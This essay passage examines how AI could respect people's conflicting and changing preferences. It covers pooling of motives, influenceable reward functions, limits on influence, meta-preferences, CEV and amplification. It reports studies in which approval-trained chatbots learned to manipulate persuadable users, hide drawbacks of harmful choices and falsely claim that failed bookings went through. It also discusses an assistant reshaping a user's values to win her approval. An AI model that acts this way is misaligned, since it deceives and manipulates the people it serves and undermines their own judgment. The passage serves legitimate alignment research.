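Kulveit prefers to start from active inference, a neuroscience theory that says the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to make some of those predictions come true. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea and she isn't, she can correct the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit likes the theory because it tries to express everything, including goals, as roughly one type of thing, "beliefs". In some versions, predictions also flow in both directions between levels of the brain. He doesn't claim to have a theory of hierarchical agency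 yet, and he describes the mathematics of active inference as unfinished.

Kulveit's "Holy grail" is a theory that can express formally that a superagent is kind to its subagents. He says some people live under something like an internal dictatorship, suppressing many of their motives, while he aims for an arrangement in which his desires "trust the whole". The woman with the dinner invitation could work every night because her career motive always overrules the other, or she could settle into a routine in which both motives do better because they belong to the same person. An AI can't aim for the second outcome if it can't measure how it differs from the first, and Kulveit accepts that how to measure empowerment remains an open question.

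Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, reviewed the post on LessWrong. She agreed that systems of several agents matter but was not entirely convinced by the hierarchical frame. She thought the question worth answering was when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A certain kind of answer might make it reasonable to treat people as single agents, and alignment researchers could then stop worrying about the parts within each person.

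In a deliberately simple test she sketched, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the uniquely best choice. Suppose two players can each pick heads, pick tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Each flip can make sense on its own if the player believes the other would outguess any fixed choice. But no goal about the results makes two random flips better for the pair than every fixed result, so the pair doesn't count as one agent, though it would if both picked heads.

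By this standard, a decisive person would count as one agent, and a disciplined cult could too, but a person who switches abruptly between motives might not. Kosoy's question is therefore narrower than Kulveit's, because it covers whether a group or person can be treated as one agent but not how the parts are faring.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out another approach in 2025, which he calls coalitional agency. He begins by criticising weighted sums. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. A sum that gives one of them more weight gives that person all the cake. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so the smallest inducement could move all the cake from one to the other. If Alice and Bob also want to be fair to each other, a weighted average of their separate utilities can't account for that.

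One critic replied that people who really valued cake this way would happily gamble for all of it, and that adding up their values works well when each extra piece of cake is worth less than the last. Critch and Russell's example supports this, since half a cake each gives 20 + 20 = 40 and a whole cake for one person gives only 30. Ngo answered that such deals break down under less ideal conditions, because Alice and Bob have reason to exaggerate their needs and whoever loses a gamble has reason to back out.

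Ngo proposes that subagents bargain over which procedure to use, choosing among those where each does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. Within a mind, these might be prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to choose goals. Such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which would fail Kulveit's third requirement. Ngo hypothesises that idealised bargaining would often lead to procedures whose market prices work as beliefs and votes as goals, but he hasn't proved it.

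### Motives as probability distributions

Ngo has since co-written a paper with theorems, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026). It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. Following active inference, the paper treats the distribution as both what the agent predicts and what it favours. The paper is mainly about neural networks, but it also applies the idea to people with desires to eat, sleep and play.

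They combine agents by logarithmic pooling. If agent i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, with the weights adding to one, the whole gives o a probability proportional to

P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

For two equally weighted agents, logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add to one. An outcome that any agent considers almost impossible becomes very unlikely for the whole, so every agent nearly has a veto. Linear pooling, the main alternative, averages the probabilities.

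An agent's welfare from an outcome is log Pᵢ(o), which is higher for outcomes it considers likelier. Lee and colleagues then define the welfare gap, which compares the agent's expected welfare under the pooled distribution P with its expected welfare under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

A positive gap means the agent gains from being part of the whole. Lee and colleagues ask when every agent can gain at once.

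With only two outcomes, pooling two conflicting motives can never benefit both. Suppose the woman must choose between work and dinner. Her career motive gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and her family motive 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights they pool to 0.5 and 0.5. In natural logarithms, each motive's expected score falls from −0.611 to −0.780, so both lose. The pooled probability always lies between those of two motives that disagree. A motive that leans toward work gains only if the pool leans toward work more strongly than it does, and the pool can't lean further than both motives.

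With a third outcome, both motives can gain. Suppose the career motive gives probabilities of 0.3999 to work, 0.6 to the split evening and 0.0001 to dinner, and the family motive swaps the figures for work and dinner. Work and dinner then each get the square root of 0.3999 × 0.0001, about 0.0063, while the split evening keeps its 0.6. After rescaling, the pool is about (0.010, 0.979, 0.010), and each motive's expected score rises from −0.674 to −0.605. Lee and colleagues' general proof uses the same pattern, in which all the agents favour a shared "default" outcome and nearly rule out one another's private outcomes.

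Averaging, also called linear pooling, wouldn't have worked. It gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which leaves each motive with a 20% chance of an outcome it almost rules out and lowers each motive's expected score to −2.33. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling no agent can gain without another losing, and they compare the method to picking one agent at random to be dictator.

Small changes to the example show that the gain under logarithmic pooling is also fragile. In each row, the family motive mirrors the career motive.

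| Career motive (work, split, dinner) | Pool | Expected score alone | Expected score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3999, 0.6, 0.0001 | 0.010, 0.979, 0.010 | −0.674 | −0.605 |
| 0.35, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.153, 0.694, 0.153 | −0.824 | −0.974 |
| 0.5999, 0.4, 0.0001 | 0.019, 0.963, 0.019 | −0.674 | −1.063 |

In the second row, the motives tolerate each other's outcomes more, and both lose. In the third, each motive likes its own outcome best and the split evening second, as in the scores at the start of this section. The pool still settles on the split evening, but both motives count as worse off. The gain in the first row depends on the motives already agreeing on what they like best. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights lets them all gain.

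The theory meets Kulveit's first requirement well. Pooling distributions produces another distribution, and replacing an agent with subagents that pool to it, at matching weights, leaves the whole unchanged. The theory partly meets the second requirement, since it describes one kind of conflict between levels. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a person might gain from joining a productive team while their desire for sleep loses. But the model treats one moment at a time, and it doesn't describe how a whole might try to change its parts.

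We can't identify a real person's parts from their pooled behaviour alone, because any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents. Armstrong and Mindermann's cake eater posed a similar problem.

The third requirement is harder to judge. The distributions represent both beliefs and goals, but with the same numbers, so the theory can't distinguish expecting something from wanting it. If an anxious motive assigns 90% probability to her losing her job, the theory would count that motive as better off if she lost it.

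The impossibility with two outcomes comes from the definition of welfare as well as from the conflict. Before Lee and colleagues equate welfare with log probability, they prove a more general result in which each agent has a separate welfare function, and there two outcomes are enough for everyone to gain. In the two-agent case, each agent is nearly certain of the outcome it dislikes. Pooling gives the two outcomes even odds, so both agents gain.

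The definition also misses what troubles Kulveit about cults. If a group reshapes its members until their distributions all match its own, every welfare gap is zero, so by this definition nobody has lost anything. The same would be true of a woman whose career motive had gradually reshaped her family motive to match it.

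## Letting the person change without steering them

Any rule for combining a person's motives works with the motives they have today, but people revise what they want. Kulveit told Filan that preferences should be free to evolve, which means somebody has to define what counts as a good process of change. This matters more once an AI is involved, because an AI that people judge by whether they approve of it can win approval by changing what they want.

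Suppose an assistant plans a woman's days. Plan A gives her 8 hours of work and 4 hours with friends, and Plan B gives her 11 hours of work and 1 hour with friends. At first she values an hour of work at 1 and an hour with friends at 2. After a day on Plan B, she cares less about her friends, much like the user of the productivity assistant, and now values an hour of work at 2 and an hour with friends at 0.5.

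| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 16 | 11 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 13 |
| Later self | 8 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 18 | 11 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 22.5 |

Each self endorses a different plan. Plan A leaves her as she was and plan B changes her, so an assistant that learns from how she rates her days afterwards compares a 16 from one self with a 22.5 from the other. It will learn to choose plan B, and she will be sincerely pleased. But a training process that adds up these ratings compares them even though they probably don't measure the same thing, just as her career and family motives had no common scale.

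### Which moment's preferences count

In the usual mathematical model, a learning AI maximises its expected total reward from one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces that function with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. To calculate a total, a designer must therefore decide which θ's reward function to use for each moment.

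Designers who assume that preferences stay fixed still make that decision, but without noticing. Carroll and colleagues work out which choice each common method most closely matches, under some simplifying assumptions. The last column applies their results to the woman's two plans.

| Training method | Whose preferences count | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system trained on long-run engagement | The person's at each moment | B, if it plans two or more days ahead |
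| Recommender system that looks one step ahead | The person's right now | A |
| Language model trained on people's ratings of its answers | The person's at the end | B |
| Reward model learned first, then maximised | The person's at the start | A |

The result in the first row depends on how far ahead the system plans. On day one, her earlier self scores plan B at 13, three points below plan A. On day two, her later self scores it at 22.5, so plan B leads by 35.5 to 32 over the two days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible selves and can't change back. If the changed person can reach a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that maximises total reward, with each moment scored by the person's self at that time, will always make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

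Short-sighted systems also cause problems. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and only a system that plans ahead will take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

Serving the person's starting preferences can trap people, even though it looks safer. A therapy chatbot fitted to a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Serving starting preferences can also push people away from where they began. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition gets him to become one, and keeps him at it after he comes to hate the life.

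Most people would call plan B manipulation, but many would thank the AI if the hours "with friends" were instead hours at a slot machine. It would then have got someone to work more and lose interest in gambling, with exactly the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make this point with different stories about one set of numbers, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right target.

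They also propose a criterion meant to avoid judging which influence is legitimate. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as having the AI do nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the total reward that self θ would expect. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other policy would be better for one possible self without being worse for another. Doing nothing always passes, because the test compares each policy with doing nothing and allows ties.

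Whether anything else passes depends on how the woman would live without the assistant. Suppose she would work 8 hours, see friends for 3 and lose an hour to scheduling. Her earlier self scores that day at 14 and her later self at 17.5. Plan A beats both scores, but plan B fails with the earlier self. If she would instead work 9 hours and see friends for 3, the scores are 15 and 19.5. Plan A then fails with the later self and plan B still fails with the earlier one, so the assistant can't choose either plan. The later self blocks plan A even though she would exist only if the assistant chose plan B.

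Carroll and colleagues compare eight such targets and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and often good, so they try to limit it rather than rule it out. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within limits on what it does to these layers. Three of the limits bear directly on plan B:

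- *Inner conflict.* The layers' disagreement about what to do, added up over time, must stay below a tolerance.
- *Later regret.* The person as they are at the end must not wish too strongly that things had gone differently.
- *Influence.* The person's preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline, either at any one moment or in total.

Under two further limits, the AI should not worsen factual errors that shape what someone wants, and it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

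The limit on regret doesn't stop plan B, because the woman's later self scores it above plan A and so has nothing to regret. The limit on inner conflict helps if the plan weakens her daily wish to see her friends but leaves her thinking of herself as a loyal friend, because those two layers then conflict. If the plan weakens both, the limit may not help, because she could end up less conflicted than she started.

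The limit on influence still has to be checked. Kanwal and Tran suggest, as one distance measure, adding up the absolute changes, which here gives |2 − 1| + |0.5 − 2| = 2.5. The theory does not determine whether 2.5 is too much. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to divide the layers, how to measure distance and regret, where to set the tolerances and which baseline to use. They describe these as research questions that also involve value judgments. They suggest that the baseline for a pupil might be a human tutor. For someone already addicted, a baseline of leaving them alone would protect the addiction.

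The formula has its own problems. Kanwal and Tran present the moment-by-moment limit as a limit on the speed of change, but it compares the person with the baseline at each moment, so a gap that took ten years to open counts the same as one that opened overnight. The running total also grows for as long as the person stays changed. At 2.5 a day, a budget of 100 would run out after 40 days, even if the change was that a pupil had come to love mathematics.

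### What AIs learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would find a strategy like plan B in practice. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, ticket bookings, advice about a risky choice, and politics.

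The advice conversations come closest to plan B. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback was unrealistic.

In the therapy conversations, users already wanted to do something harmful, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users would reward this, the model still learned to identify them from details of their background, and it behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

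Adding safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Filtering stopped these lies but led the chatbot to talk users out of travelling instead.

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation. Williams and colleagues found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. But they wrote the persuadable users themselves and tested no real ones, so the results don't show how often this manipulation would happen with real people.

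*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million real users' conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The ratings covered whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with Claude's, or hand Claude actions that ought to express the user's own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe risk, with severe potential in 0.076% of conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% for software development.

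Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". The classifiers found no case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgments. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect a case only if the user noticed the change and mentioned it in the same conversation. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect plan B, which would require following a person's preferences over weeks.

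Rates this low are also hard to trust. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, suspected that the false-alarm rate could be higher than the reported rates. The classifier could have a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand even though over 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues say their figures aren't precise estimates. The 8% figure is less open to this doubt, and it concerns a common kind of use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations sought such guidance.

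Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values, probably because many regretted it, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was therefore low when users noticed the harm and high when they didn't, as the flattery experiments would suggest.

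Companies often train on a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts to draw out disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. On this evidence, ordinary training at Anthropic wouldn't produce the manipulation that Williams and colleagues saw, but it also wouldn't remove the disempowering replies a model already gives.

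### Letting reflection decide

If we can't use approval to tell good change from bad, perhaps we can use people's own views about how they want to change. A smoker, for example, might wish to want cigarettes less. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such wishes second-order desires in 1971, and alignment researchers usually call them meta-preferences. If the woman wants to remain someone who cares about her friends, an AI that respects this wish would reject plan B.

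In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar reply that simple versions of this idea move the conflict up a level. A person's preferences and meta-preferences can adjust to each other until they reach a fixed point, where neither calls for any more change. The woman who values her friends and wants to go on valuing them is at one fixed point. After plan B, she may be at another, where she values her work and wants to stay ambitious. Kulveit and Hadshar expect people to have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many.

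Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he had accepted this. He argued that any process said to have a single fixed point must have been biased toward it somewhere, and that many of the possible fixed points are good. In his view, people only need to build a reasoning process that is trustworthy by their own standards.

Kulveit said he was worried less about the number of end points than about not understanding the process you have set up, in which case "you will end in a bad place". He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but he wouldn't trust a series of ever more powerful GPT models that deliberated for just as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner accepted this reply as fair.

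The two are closer than they first appear, since both make the outcome depend on a process people have reason to trust. Steiner's argument removes the objection that reflection might not give a unique answer. But it doesn't help anyone recognise a trustworthy process, and if plan B had changed a woman, she would judge the process by her new standards.

Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea of having people deliberate at length, but an AI that could run the process reliably would already have to be well aligned. Somebody would also have to choose what the participants read, whom they talked to and when they stopped, and each choice could influence their conclusions.

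Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and then act on that. Kulveit and Hadshar think CEV aims at the right problem, but ask what it means "in the language of training objectives, loss functions and code". When Kulveit asked in the interview what CEV's equations looked like, Filan answered that there aren't any.

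Carroll and colleagues class CEV as serving a "privileged" self, and their objection would still apply even with the equations. Somebody has to decide which self to privilege, and people may never be able to become the selves they aspire to. Serving such a self can also move the real person away from it, as happened to the reluctant poet. The order of extrapolation might matter too, giving the woman's friends a weight of 2 if she first imagined being old and alone, and 0.5 if she first imagined the career she could have had.

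A commenter who had worked on Carroll and colleagues' paper rated meta-preferences above both long deliberation and CEV. The commenter thought meta-preferences might work for "most of the way" before running into the same conceptual limits as ordinary preferences. That seems about right for the woman's assistant. It could easily ask her on the first morning whether she wants to care less about her friends, and that would probably be enough to stop plan B.

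### Leaving the problem to later AIs

Designers could also leave all this to more capable AIs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed building them in repeated steps. In the first step, called "amplification", a person works with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they do better than the person could alone. Developers then train a new assistant to match the team's work, and repeat the cycle. If each round preserves what the person cares about, the final system could work out the person's values better than anyone can today.

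Kulveit recalls talking to Christiano about this many years ago, and his impression was that they disagreed about how much inner conflict matters. He thinks that if the process starts with conflicting values, it can end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He compares this to the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that a clever moral philosopher could lead him, one plausible step at a time, to a conclusion he would find horrible. AIs will probably be better at leading people this way than any philosopher.

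He told Filan that even a few rounds of amplification might upset the balance among a person's motives. He doesn't think the problem can wait until there are AI research assistants of roughly human ability, because they too will probably represent some preferences more easily than others.

By 2025 Kulveit was somewhat less gloomy. He still saw no good answer, but he wrote that existing AIs already extrapolate a lot from people's values, and that the results sometimes seem "surprisingly sane". He suggested that people might get lucky, or that more of morality might be convergent, meaning that different starting points lead to similar conclusions. He added that these systems aren't necessarily what AI companies want or what traditional alignment research aims for. Sane answers to today's questions are limited evidence about a long chain of amplification, in which each system starts from the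 last one's conclusions.

One commenter agreed that extrapolated values can end up anywhere, and doubted that morality converges at all, but thought this hardly mattered for safety. If AIs reliably follow instructions, people can tell them not to extrapolate to conclusions that involve torturing or killing anyone. On this view, the danger lies in plans like CEV, which would base alignment on extrapolated values.

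This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI will reason its way into causing a catastrophe, as long as the instructions hold. It helps less with the woman whose days the assistant plans. The assistant can follow her instructions every morning, but from the second day of plan B, she no longer misses her friends much when she gives them.
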